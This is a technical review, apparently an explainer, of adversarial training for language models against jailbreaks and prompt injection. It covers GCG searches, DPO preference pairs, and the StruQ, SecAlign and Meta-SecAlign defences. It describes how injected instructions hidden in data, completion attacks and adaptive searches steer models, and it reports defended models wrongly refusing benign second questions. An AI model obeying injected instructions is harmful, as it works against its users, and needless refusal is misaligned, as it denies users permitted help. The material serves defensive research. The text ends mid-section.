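# Target-side adversarial training for language models, and how it compares with searching for attacks on the input

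## Background: adversarial training, and why text makes it expensive

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning model harder to fool. Developers look for inputs on which the current model fails, train it to answer them correctly, and then look again, since the model has changed. The method comes from image classification, where an attacker can make a classifier mislabel a picture by altering the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Similarly, a carefully worded prompt or an instruction hidden in a web page can make a language model do something its developer or user did not want. Adversarial training is harder to apply to language models because finding the most damaging wording takes a lot of computing. Target-side adversarial training is a family of methods that skip this search. Developers instead generate wrong responses that an attacker might want and train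 the model to prefer the right response.

### The min-max objective

The usual mathematical statement of adversarial training comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an input, such as a picture, and $y$ is its correct label. The pair is drawn from a data distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that distribution. Training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$. The loss $L$ grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker's change to the input is $\delta$, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes the attacker may make. For pictures, $\mathcal{S}$ typically contains the changes that alter no pixel by more than a small fixed amount $\varepsilon$.

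In the formula, the inner maximisation is the attacker's step, which holds the model fixed and finds the permitted change to the input that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is the defender's step, which adjusts the parameters to keep the loss low even under that change. In practice, developers alternate between the two, attacking the current model and then training it on the attacked inputs.

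The formula is attractive because it comes with a guarantee. If the loss is small for the worst change in $\mathcal{S}$, it is small for every other change in $\mathcal{S}$, so no permitted attack works. But the guarantee holds only if the developer has found the worst change, or something close to it. If the search was poor, the developer learns little from a low loss.

For images, searching well is cheap. A pixel's brightness is (nearly enough) a continuous quantity, so one can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives for every pixel the direction of change that would raise the loss. The simplest attack moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in its bad direction, all at once:

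$$x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

This takes a single gradient computation. A stronger attack takes several smaller steps and moves the result back into the box whenever it falls outside. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss levelled off after a small number of steps. They also restarted the search from 100,000 random points around the same picture, and the runs ended at very similar loss values. This suggests that gradient methods are unlikely to find a worse example, though one may still exist.

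### Why the same step is hard for text

A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, so a gradient exists, but a small step along it leads to numbers that don't correspond to any token. An attacker who has to send text must instead swap one whole token for another. The gradient describes very small changes, so it is a poor guide to the effect of a whole swap, and the attacker has to run the model on the changed text to measure that effect.

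With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 20-token attack has about a million possible single-token swaps, and there are about $10^{94}$ possible strings in all. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the standard search of this kind, uses the model's gradients to narrow down the candidate swaps, tests a batch of them on the model, keeps the best and repeats. The goal is to maximize the probability of one response that the attacker chose beforehand. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) puts the search at 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries for a single 20-token string. Inside a training loop, a developer would have to run a search of roughly this size for every example, and repeat it as the model changed.

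Text also lacks a natural set $\mathcal{S}$. The small box makes sense for images because a person might look at them and notice something odd. Nobody has to inspect a language model's input, so the attacker can write anything that fits in the context window. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2026) adapts the objective to language models by replacing the box with all the prompts an attacker can construct from a harmful request, and the loss with the probability that the model complies. This set is so large and varied that a search for odd token strings can miss a plain rephrasing that works just as well.

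A partial workaround is to perturb the model's internal representations instead of the text during training, so the attack can use values between those of real tokens. This is much faster and has helped against some attacks, but Chen, Peng and colleagues (*SecPO*, 2026) tried a version of it against instructions hidden in data and did not find it effective.

### An early attempt with human-written attacks

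In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) made one of the first attempts at adversarial training for chat models. They estimated that GCG takes five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks in computer vision, and concluded that they could not run it during training. Instead, they fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, an open model, on ordinary instructions mixed with hand-written attack prompts. They drew 20% of the examples from a large collection of these prompts and trained the model to refuse them.

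Training on the extra hand-written prompts barely helped. GCG succeeded 96% of the time whether or not the model had been trained on them. When training started from a model that had already learned to follow instructions, the extra prompts reduced compliance with plain harmful requests from 95% to 89%, but GCG still succeeded 95% of the time. This is weaker evidence against adversarial training than it may seem, because the hand-written prompts were a different kind of attack from the one in the test and nobody updated them as the model changed, so the inner maximisation was mostly missing.

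Jain and colleagues also tried lowering the probability of the harmful answer paired with each prompt while raising the probability of the refusal. With 20% attack prompts, the model mostly repeated the words "cannot" or "harm", and with fewer it repeated a single token. Training against a wrong response is the core of target-side methods, so they need a way to do it that keeps the model working.

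Researchers have since run the search for attacks during training. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, kept a pool of GCG attacks and improved a few of them at each step, rather than starting from scratch every time. Chen and colleagues used a second language model to propose and refine the attacks. Defenders can now consider input search, but it still takes enough compute that the less compute-intensive method is worth understanding.

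### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Two kinds of attack recur in this literature, and they differ in who the attacker is. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to get the model to comply with a harmful request that its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, the user is benign, and someone else has placed an instruction in data that the model reads for the user, such as an email or a web page.

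A user asks an assistant which hotel on a web page is cheapest. The user's question is the trusted instruction, and the correct response is Hotel A. The owner of Hotel C has hidden an instruction in the page to recommend Hotel C, which is called the injected instruction. The recommendation of Hotel C is the attacker target, the response the attacker wants.

Prompt injection gives the attacker less control over the input than jailbreaking does. The owner of Hotel C can change only the data, not the user's question or the developer's instructions, whereas a jailbreaker writes the whole user prompt. But a prompt injector's goals are much less restricted, as Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *LOCALALIGN*. Jailbreakers want outputs that break a safety policy, and the policy roughly defines what those are. A prompt injector may want anything, such as a leaked password, a deleted file,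 or a harmless sentence that names the wrong hotel. The attack succeeds if the model follows the injected instruction, whether or not the result violates any policy.

This changes what the defender has to write for training. One refusal can serve as the correct response to many jailbreak requests, but the correct response under prompt injection is the answer to whatever the user asked, so it varies with the input. The wrong responses vary even more.

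### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

A preference pair is two responses to the same input, one preferred and one rejected. In the hotel case, the input is the user's question and the tampered page. The preferred response recommends Hotel A, and the rejected one recommends Hotel C. Developers began using preference pairs to train models on human judgements of which of two answers is better, but a developer who knows the correct response and the attacker's target can build the pairs without collecting such judgements.

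The most common loss for such pairs is direct preference optimisation (DPO), from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. SecAlign, a prompt-injection defence on which much later work builds, uses it too. For one pair the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} \;-\; \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

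The preferred response is $y_w$ and the rejected one is $y_l$ (for "win" and "lose"). $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to response $y$ on input $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same quantity for the reference model, usually a frozen copy from before training. The first fraction measures how much more probable the preferred response has become since training began, and the second does the same for the rejected response. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so the loss is close to zero when the first term is well above the second. With a larger constant $\beta$, the probabilities don't have to move as far before that happens, which keeps the model closer to the reference.

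Suppose each response is a few sentences long, and that on the tampered page the reference model gives the Hotel A response a log-probability of −40 and the Hotel C response −20, so the attack succeeds on the untrained model. Let $\beta$ be 0.1, the value that Chen and colleagues use. At the start the model and the reference are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0)$, about 0.69. If training lowers the Hotel C response to −30 and leaves Hotel A unchanged, the bracket becomes $0.1\times(0+10)=1$ and the loss falls to 0.31. If training continues until Hotel A is at −30 and Hotel C at −50, the bracket is $0.1\times(10+30)=4$ and the loss is about 0.02.

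At the middle stage, the loss has more than halved, but the Hotel C response is still about 22,000 times as probable as the correct one, with a log-probability of −30 against −40. DPO rewards improvement over the reference model, so if the reference model strongly prefers the wrong response, the trained model can improve a lot and still prefer it.

Each gradient step on the loss pushes the probability of $y_w$ up and that of $y_l$ down, and a weight on both pushes shrinks as the model learns to separate the two. In the example the weight falls from 0.5 to 0.27 and then to 0.02, so the pair has less and less effect on training. Rafailov and colleagues report that a naive version without this weight can make the model degenerate. The harsher variant that Jain's group tried also had no such weight, which may well be why it collapsed, though they did not test this explanation.

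### How researchers count successful attacks

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test cases in which the attack gets the behaviour the attacker wanted. It can depend heavily on how success is judged. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that translates harmful requests into less common languages. Its ASR was 96.0% when any response without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, and 2.7% when a language model judged whether the response actually helped. Many of the responses counted as successes by the first method only translated the request back into English.

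ASR@k is the share of cases in which at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. It rises with $k$ even when the attack gets no better. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, ASR@k is $1-(1-p)^k$. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that with $p$ = 1%, 90 attempts give about a 60% chance of success. With 800 attempts, a budget that several recent evaluations use, the same formula gives more than 99.9%. Real searches use failed attempts to choose later ones, so their attempts are not independent, but an ASR is still hard to interpret without $k$.

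Even $k$ can understate the effort behind an attack. Chen and colleagues report ASR@10 for one attack that first trains an attacker model against the particular defended model. Their settings imply that this training takes about 15,000 trial responses, none of which count towards the ten.

A static attack follows a fixed template, regardless of how the defended model responds. An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence or found by searching against it. Which kind is used can decide whether a defence seems to work. When Nasr and colleagues tested Spotlighting, a defence that marks off part of the prompt with delimiters, static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while their adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time.

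### The two parts of an attack

Any of these attacks has two parts, the wording of the input and the response the attacker wants. On the input side, the owner of Hotel C could keep the same goal and try thousands of phrasings of the hidden instruction, which is how GCG and related methods search. On the target side, the owner could keep the phrasing plain and change the goal from a recommendation of Hotel C to, say, a poem or a wrong price for Hotel A. Gong and colleagues observe that a defender can make training harder on either side, and that only the input side requires a search over tokens. On the target side, the defender can simply ask a language model to write a wrong response that is difficult to reject. The hope is that a model trained to reject enough well-chosen wrong responses will still reject them when an attacker finds a wording it has never seen.

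## What target-side training approximates

Gong and colleagues use a weather forecast to show how an attack's target and wording can both vary. The user asks whether the forecast indicates a sunny or cloudy day and wants "true" or "false" as the answer. The correct response is "True". An attacker who can write in the forecast might add an instruction to multiply a number, with "98" as the target response, or ask whether the forecast suggests rain, with "False" as the target. "98" is a far target because it differs from the correct response in both task and format, while "False" is a near target. The attacker can write either instruction plainly or search for a wording that the model is more likely to follow.

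In full adversarial training, the inner maximisation would find the worst combination of wording and target for the current model. Input-side training searches only over wordings, while target-side training considers only targets and replaces the search over them with something that takes much less compute.

### The full inner problem

*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023) works out a two-part version of the problem for image classifiers. The attacker looks for the combination of a permitted change to the picture and a wrong class that gives the largest margin, which is the classifier's score for the wrong class minus its score for the correct one. Robey and colleagues prove that if the largest margin is positive, the classifier gets the changed picture wrong, and otherwise no permitted change can fool the classifier.

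An attacker who maximises the usual training loss without targeting a wrong class can miss a working attack. Suppose a classifier has 1,000 classes, and one change to the picture gives each a probability of about 0.1%, with the correct class very slightly ahead. Another change puts the correct class just below 50% and a single wrong class just above it, so the classifier answers wrongly. The loss is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability, which is about 6.9 for the even spread and 0.7 for the near tie. The attacker therefore picks the even spread, and the classifier still answers correctly.

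For a language model, let $u$ be the trusted instruction, $d$ the data, $w$ the text that the attacker inserts into the data, $t$ the attacker target and $y_c$ the correct response. The full inner problem is then

$$\max_{w}\;\max_{t\in\mathcal{T}}\;\Big[\log \pi_\theta(t\mid u,\,d\oplus w)\;-\;\log \pi_\theta(y_c\mid u,\,d\oplus w)\Big]$$

where $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of wrong responses and $d\oplus w$ is the data with the attacker's text inserted.

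The proof for classifiers doesn't fully carry over to language models. A classifier's answer is the class with the highest score, whereas a language model often samples its response, and the correct answer may have many wordings that share the probability. A wrong response can therefore outrank $y_c$ while the model still answers correctly most of the time. The analogy is close for one-word answers such as "True" and "False". Attackers also rarely need one exact string. In *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) score every response the model might give and maximise the expected score. Searching for one fixed response is a biased special case of this method.

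Input-side training fixes the target at some $t_0$ and searches over the wording:

$$\max_{w}\;\Big[\log \pi_\theta(t_0\mid u,\,d\oplus w)\;-\;\log \pi_\theta(y_c\mid u,\,d\oplus w)\Big]$$

The adversarial training of Chen and colleagues has this form, but they measure an attack's success differently. For each training example, they draw a second example at random and use its instruction as the attacker's goal. They then try 240 wordings of that instruction against the latest version of the model and keep the most successful one. Instead of measuring the probability of an exact string, they have another language model rate from 1 to 10 how far the response has moved towards the attacker's goal. Because the second example is random, that goal is usually far from the user's request. In one training example, the user wants a program that finds prime numbers and the attacker wants an anagram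 of "fire".

Target-side training fixes the wording. In Gong and colleagues' formula there is no injected text at all, only the original data:

$$\max_{t\neq y_c}\;\log \pi_\theta(t\mid u,\,d)$$

This is the wrong response to which the model already assigns the highest probability. The formula omits the probability of the correct response because it doesn't depend on $t$ once the wording is fixed. The formula therefore still gives the target with the largest margin, but only for an empty $w$.

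The maximum loss over some combinations of wording and target can't exceed the maximum over all of them. A model may therefore have a low loss on every wording for one target, or on every target with one wording, and still fail on a combination that its training left out.

Another guarantee concerns the training step. Mądry and colleagues rely on Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, which implies roughly that a small training step that lowers the loss on the worst example also lowers the worst-case loss. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that the theorem doesn't strictly apply even to image training, where the search is inexact, though the resulting classifiers do resist the kind of change they trained on. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that the training step can be misleading if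 the search ends far from the worst example. Target-side training doesn't try to get close to the worst combination, so the theorem offers it little support and the case for it has to be empirical.

### From the likeliest wrong response to a single prompt

Robey and colleagues can run a separate search for each wrong class because the image set they use has only ten classes. Gong and colleagues calculate that a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ ten-token responses. They conclude that a small set of hand-written attacker targets covers almost none of these responses, and that models trained on such a set therefore do badly against new targets.

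Most of these $10^{47}$ strings are gibberish that no attacker would want and no model would write. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measures the branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens. At the start of a response, it can be as low as 1.2 in models tuned to be helpful and safe, compared with 12 in the same models before tuning. If those values held for ten tokens, a tuned model would effectively have about 6 plausible responses and an untuned one about 60 billion. But these figures are for ordinary prompts, and an injected instruction is meant to make an unusual response likely, so the number of responses an attacker could realistically obtain could be anywhere between 6 and $10^{47}$.

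Generated targets, like hand-written ones, can cover only a tiny part of the space. Twenty thousand of them would cover about $2\times10^{-43}$ of it. Training on a sample of targets can only work if the model generalises to targets outside the sample, so a target's value depends on how much the model learns from it.

The most likely wrong response is a sensible target because it is the mistake the model is closest to making. The defender gets a target suited to the particular model without searching over wordings, but learns nothing about which wordings are dangerous. The target may also go out of date. Gong and colleagues define it for the model after a warm-up with Meta-SecAlign, a later version of SecAlign, and the formula doesn't account for later changes to the model.

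Taken literally, the formula also has some unsuitable solutions. The most likely response that differs from "True" may well be "True." with a full stop, which is also correct. It may also be an empty response, which is a poor target for the attacker. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, ran an exact search for LLaMA-7B's most likely output and found that it was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts. For two versions fine-tuned to follow instructions, the figures were 16% and 7.7%. These are old models, and newer ones may have this problem less often.

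A model's most likely response, even when it is sensible, may represent very little of what the model does. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates this with a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. The most likely sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but it comes up only about once in 38,000 attempts. So for long responses, a defender who lowers the probability of the single most likely mistake leaves nearly all the other mistakes as likely as before, unless the model generalises. This suggests that a plausible wrong answer from an approximate method may be more useful for training than the exact solution.

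Gong and colleagues' next move is to replace the likeliest wrong response with the one closest to the correct response:

$$\min_{t}\;\mathrm{dist}_{u}(t,\,y_c)\quad\text{subject to}\quad t\neq y_c$$

The distance compares the two responses in the context of the user's instruction. The defender starts looking near $y_c$, the model's own answer to the clean input, on the reasoning that the warm-up has made this answer more probable and that similar answers should therefore be plausible too. But nothing in the mathematics makes a nearby response likely. The warm-up could even make nearby responses less likely, because probabilities add up to one. If training raises "True" from 90% to 99%, all the other responses, including "False", have to share 1% instead of 10%. At best, nearby targets are more likely than other wrong responses, and that would have to be tested.

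A further change protects utility. If a developer trained the model to reject every response close to the correct one, the model might stop reacting to real changes in the data. When the forecast changes to heavy rain, "False" is the correct answer. Gong and colleagues therefore require the wrong response to be the direct answer to an injected instruction:

$$\min_{w}\;\mathrm{dist}_{u}\big(f(w),\,y_c\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(w)\neq y_c$$

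Here $f(w)$ is the model's answer when it receives $w$ directly as an instruction. Each pair now represents a real prompt-injection failure, and the training penalises the model for obeying text in the data. However, the formula excludes responses that don't directly answer a single instruction, such as one that answers the user's question and then does what the attacker wants.

The wording $w$ appears in this formula again, but only because it determines the target. The formula doesn't measure whether the model would obey $w$ when $w$ appears inside the data, so an instruction the model already ignores can score as well as one it follows.

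Finally, Gong and colleagues replace the minimisation with one generation step,

$$w = G(u,\,d,\,y_c)$$

in which a language model receives a prompt $G$ and writes an instruction that belongs to the same family of tasks as the user's, can be carried out on the same data and has a meaningfully different answer. This reduces the search to a single model call. It also removes the last trace of optimisation, since the generation step neither measures a distance nor compares candidates. The correct response appears in the formula, but the actual prompt leaves it out, so the generator works only from the user's instruction and the data. It can aim for a related task, but it has little control over how close the two answers turn out to be. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that a more exhaustive search might find stronger examples.

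### Are near targets really likelier?

Only one measurement supports substituting the nearest wrong response for the most likely one. Gong and colleagues took a model trained with SecAlign and 6,133 examples from AlpacaFarm, a collection of ordinary instructions. They computed embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, for the user's prompt followed by the correct response and for the same prompt followed by the attacker target. They then compared the distance between the two embeddings with the log-probability that the model gave to the attacker target. The correlation was −0.22, so nearer targets tended to be more likely.

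Squaring this gives 0.05, so distance accounts for about 5% of the variance in log-probability. With over 6,000 examples, the correlation is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is weak. If both quantities were normally distributed, the nearer of two randomly chosen targets would be the more likely one about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

Length could explain some of the correlation. The log-probabilities are totals for whole responses, so every extra token lowers them. A response of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a total probability of 12%, while one of two tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, has 25%. If near targets tend to be shorter than far ones, their length alone will make them look likelier, but if they tend to be longer, the real relationship is stronger than −0.22. Gong and colleagues also left out every example whose target had a mean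 token probability below 0.1. Removing one end of a range usually weakens a correlation, so the correlation across all examples may be stronger.

A bigger problem is that each of the 6,133 points comes from a different example. The argument depends on comparing targets within one request, such as whether "False" is more likely than "98" as an answer about this forecast. A correlation across requests could arise because some requests have both closer targets and more predictable answers. An experiment with several targets for each request would test the premise much better.

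Attacks provide more direct evidence. Chen and colleagues tested models on 1,838 cases from DTaP-Bench, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks with prewritten injections. In 481 of these cases, the injected instruction is close in meaning to the user's task. In one, the user asks for a diagnosis and the attacker asks for a wrong but plausible one. Without a defence, Qwen3.6-27B followed the injection in 58.8% of the close cases, and the overall results imply a rate of about 48% in the rest. With Meta-SecAlign, the same model's rates were 55.1% and about 43%. Chen and colleagues' own model followed the injection in 12.3% of the close cases and about 6% of the rest.

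Close injections worked more often against all three models, and about twice as often against the best-defended one. The gap is more modest for the other two, and the close cases may also differ from the rest in subject or difficulty. Still, this comparison supports near targets better than the correlation does, because it measures whether attacks succeed.

Other defences show a similar weakness. *SecInfer* (2025) describes a defence that chooses among several candidate responses while the model is in use. When the user and the attacker both asked for sentiment analysis, the defence reduced the ASR only from 90% to 79%, because the attacker's answer also looked valid to the user. In *PIArena*, Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested a range of defences and found that they struggle when the injected task aligns with the user's.

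*Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) suggests that some injections, such as one that asks an agent to secretly copy a stranger into a thank-you email, may fail because they are far from the user's task. Its experiments didn't vary distance separately from other features of the task, so this remains a hypothesis.

The evidence suggests that near targets are more dangerous on average, but that distance poorly predicts which target is the most dangerous. This justifies including near targets in training, but not using the nearest wrong response as a substitute for the worst one.

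Another argument for near targets doesn't depend on their probability. A model can learn to reject "98" because the user asked for "true" or "false", without using any information about where the instruction came from. That shortcut doesn't work against "False", which has the right format, so the model has to work out which question it should be answering. Gong and colleagues similarly say that the far target is relatively easy to separate from the correct response, but their correlation doesn't test this.

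### Which attacks each kind of training covers

The weather example gives four combinations of wording and target. The table shows which kind of training uses each of them.

| | Far target ("98") | Near target ("False") |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain wording** | Training on templates with fixed targets | Target-side training |
| **Optimised wording** | Input-side training with random targets | Neither |

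Gong and colleagues' method covers both cells in the top row, because the warm-up uses templates with unrelated targets. Chen and colleagues' search starts from the same kind of template and moves down the left-hand column. A random target will occasionally be near the correct response, but only by chance.

The empty cell matters because an attack may succeed only there. As an invented example, suppose that the margin, the log-probability of the attacker target minus that of the correct response, is −9 for "98" and −3 for "False" with plain wording. After a search over wordings, it is −2 for "98" and +1 for "False". Only "False" with the searched wording is more likely than the correct answer. A developer who checked the model on the examples from either kind of training would not find this attack.

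The bottom row is at least as hard to defend as the top row, because a search can always keep the plain wording if it finds nothing better. The columns have no such guaranteed order. If near targets were no more dangerous than far ones, the bottom-left cell would be about as hard as any, and input-side training with random targets would come close to covering the worst case. The case for adding near targets to a search over wordings is therefore only as strong as the evidence that they are more dangerous.

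Training in one cell may also help in another. Chen and colleagues trained their model on random targets, but it still did far better than Meta-SecAlign on the 481 close cases. They had also changed the loss, so the search may not explain the whole difference. In the other direction, Gong and colleagues report that training on plainly worded near targets also makes GCG less effective when it searches for a wording that produces a far target. Neither result comes from the bottom-right cell, where the attacker picks a near target and also searches for the best wording.

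## Preference pairs with fixed attacker targets

The earliest defences in this line train a model to ignore prompt injections that take almost no work to produce. For each training example, the developer takes an instruction from elsewhere in the same dataset and pastes it into the data. The developer creates these injections once, before training, so they stay the same as the model changes. Three such defences, StruQ, SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign, build on one another, and Sizhe Chen is the first author of all three papers.

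### StruQ: keeping instructions and data apart

A language model normally receives the user's instruction and the data as one string of text, and nothing in the string reliably marks where the data begins. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) compares this to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field meant for, say, a name. Programmers solved that problem by sending the command and the data to the database separately, and StruQ imitates this.

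A program in front of the model puts reserved tokens around the trusted instruction and the data. It also deletes any copies of these tokens from the data, so an attacker can't end the data section early and open a fake instruction section. The program repeats the deletion until none are left, because deleting one token can join the text on either side to form a new one.

The model still has to learn what the tokens mean. StruQ fine-tunes it on a set of ordinary instructions and leaves half of them unchanged to preserve utility. In a quarter of the examples, the data ends with an instruction from another, randomly chosen example. In the remaining quarter, a fake response comes before the new instruction, as if the model had already finished the user's task and received another. This is known as a completion attack. (Examples without any data stay clean, since there is nowhere to put an injection.)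 The training target is always the correct response $y_c$ to the trusted instruction, and the loss is the standard one for fine-tuning:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{StruQ}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)$$

On Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, the best static attack succeeded 96% of the time without the defence and at most 2% of the time with it. Utility, measured by how often a GPT-4 judge preferred the model's answers to those of a reference model, rose from 67.2% to 67.6% for Llama and fell from 80.0% to 78.7% for Mistral. However, GCG still succeeded against both defended models more than half the time.

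### SecAlign: adding the rejected response

*SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2024) attributes this weakness to StruQ's loss, which contains only the correct response. In a classifier with a few classes, raising the probability of the right class has to lower the others, but a language model has so many possible responses that this hardly constrains any particular one. If the log-probability of the correct response rises from −40 to −30, the response becomes 22,000 times as likely, but its probability is still less than a trillionth, so the probability of the attacker target need not fall.

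SecAlign trains on preference pairs with the DPO loss. Each injected instruction comes from another example in the dataset, so that example's answer serves as the rejected response. In 90% of the pairs the instruction is injected as is, and in the other 10% it is injected with a completion attack. All the injections go at the end of the prompt's data section.

On Llama-7B, StruQ lowered the average log-probability of the rejected response to −140. SecAlign lowered it to −300 without making the correct response less likely. At these values, neither model is likely to write that exact response to a training input. SecAlign's further reduction is useful only if it carries over to inputs outside the training set that an attacker has worded to make the rejected response more likely.

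On AlpacaFarm, none of the static attacks that Chen and colleagues tried worked on any of five SecAlign models, whereas the best one succeeded 51% of the time against the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On a larger benchmark with a different injection in each case, one static attack succeeded against the SecAlign version of that model 11.0% of the time with the injection at the start of the data, 3.6% in the middle and 6.5% at the end. Chen and colleagues describe their fixed templates as a loose substitute for the inner maximisation, since the attacks don't depend on the current model.

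They also warned that each of their utility tests contained only one trusted instruction, so they couldn't tell how the models would handle several. This gap proved serious when Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, applied SecAlign to the larger Llama-3.3-70B and tested it on AgentDojo. This benchmark has 97 tasks in which an agent uses tools, for example to read files and make payments. The undefended model completed 59.8% of the tasks, and the SecAlign model completed 6.2%.

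### Building a Meta-SecAlign pair

Meta-SecAlign keeps SecAlign's loss but changes where the injections go and who writes the responses. Suppose that the dataset contains an example with the instruction "give a recipe for this dish" and the data "omelette". The developer builds a pair as follows:

1. Draw another example at random, such as a question about the origins of yoga, and insert it into the data next to "omelette".
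2. Give the undefended model the recipe task without the injection. Its omelette recipe becomes the preferred response.
3. Give the undefended model the yoga question alone. Its answer becomes the rejected response.

If $u$ and $d$ are the trusted instruction and its data, $u'$ and $d'$ are the instruction and data of the other example, and $f$ is the undefended model, the pair is

$$x=(u,\;d\oplus u'\oplus d'),\qquad y_w=f(u,d),\qquad y_l=f(u',d')$$

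The undefended model can write good training responses even if it can't resist prompt injection, because it never sees the instruction and the injection together. The injected tasks are ordinary requests, so it also has no reason to refuse them.

The injection goes at the end of the data in 45% of the pairs and at the beginning in another 45%. The remaining 10% are completion attacks, which have to go at the end because they imitate the next turn of a conversation. Chen and colleagues built 19,157 pairs this way. Training the 70B model on them took seven hours on eight H200 GPUs, and training an 8B model takes less than half an hour on eight H100s.

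The table compares several versions of Llama-3.3-70B, trained to show what each change contributes, on AgentDojo, SEP and InjecAgent. SEP has 9,160 ordinary instructions, each with its own injection, and InjecAgent has 1,054 cases in which an injection asks an agent to call a harmful tool. Text-davinci-003 is an old OpenAI model that wrote the responses in SecAlign's dataset.

| Who wrote the responses | Injection position | AgentDojo utility | AgentDojo ASR | SEP ASR | InjecAgent ASR |
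|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (undefended model) | – | 59.8% | 14.7% | 99.7% | 53.8% |
| The model itself | End only | 15.5% | 0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| The model itself | Varied | 84.5% | 1.9% | 4.0% | 0.5% |
| text-davinci-003 | Varied | 15.5% | 0% | 3.4% | 2.4% |
| GPT-5 | Varied | 57.7% | 7.7% | 36.2% | 28.5% |

### Why the position matters

When every injection comes at the end, a model can do well in training by ignoring the last instruction it sees, whoever wrote it. In one AgentDojo task, the system message gives general rules for using tools, and the user then asks the agent to read a notice from the landlord and adjust the rent payment. The agent hasn't read any untrusted data yet, so the user's request is the last instruction. The model trained with injections only at the end returned an empty response, while the one trained with varied positions called the tool that reads the file.

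This also explains why the end-only model has an ASR of 0% on AgentDojo. An agent that does nothing can't do what the attacker wants, so the score is weak evidence that the model resists attacks.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, found a similar pattern by putting two harmless exam questions into one prompt. A Mistral model trained with SecAlign refused 1.1% of the questions placed first and 89.6% of those placed second. Without the defence, it refused 2.3% of those placed second. StruQ had a similar effect on Llama-3, which refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second. The study did not include Meta-SecAlign.

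Varying the position raised AgentDojo utility by 69 percentage points, but part of that gain is specific to this model. The trained model scored 25 points higher than the undefended one, and there is no obvious reason why a defence against injections would make an agent more capable. Chen and colleagues found in the logs that the undefended Llama often failed to produce a usable tool call or kept restarting its calls, and that the training removed both problems, though they don't know why. On the three other models for which they report AgentDojo results, Meta-SecAlign lowered utility by one to two points, so the position change is more fairly described as preventing a large loss of utility.

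It may not remove every shortcut, either. Even when the injection is at the beginning of the data, it still comes after the trusted instruction, so the rule "obey whatever comes first" fits every training pair. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, show that models can learn such rules. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to follow the system message and treat the user's text as data. On one type of attack, the model did this 100% of the time, but less than 50% of the time when they put harmless general sentences before the main instruction. More varied training data reduced the problem, but they expect an endless process of finding and patching shortcuts.

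Meta-SecAlign has learned more than a rule about order. On AgentDojo it follows the user's request even though the system message comes first. Chen and colleagues also hid 2 to 10 versions of the same injection in the middle of news articles, a position that never occurs in its training. The undefended Llama-3.3-70B followed them in 52.9% of cases and the Meta-SecAlign version in none. They also asked both models to rewrite sentences that were instructions. The undefended model rewrote 19.8% correctly and the defended one 78.9%, so the training helped the model treat an instruction as text to work on.

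But every training pair also teaches the model to ignore instructions in the data, and changing the injection's position does not help with this. *ReasAlign* (2026) describes a case in which the user asks the model to follow the instructions in a submitted text that contains both the real task and an injection. Meta-SecAlign ignored both. Chen and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the agent knows which parts of its input to trust. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentDyn* that agents often need instructions from outside sources, such as a request to log in before paying. They built 60 tasks that each depend on at least one such instruction.

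### Why it matters who writes the responses

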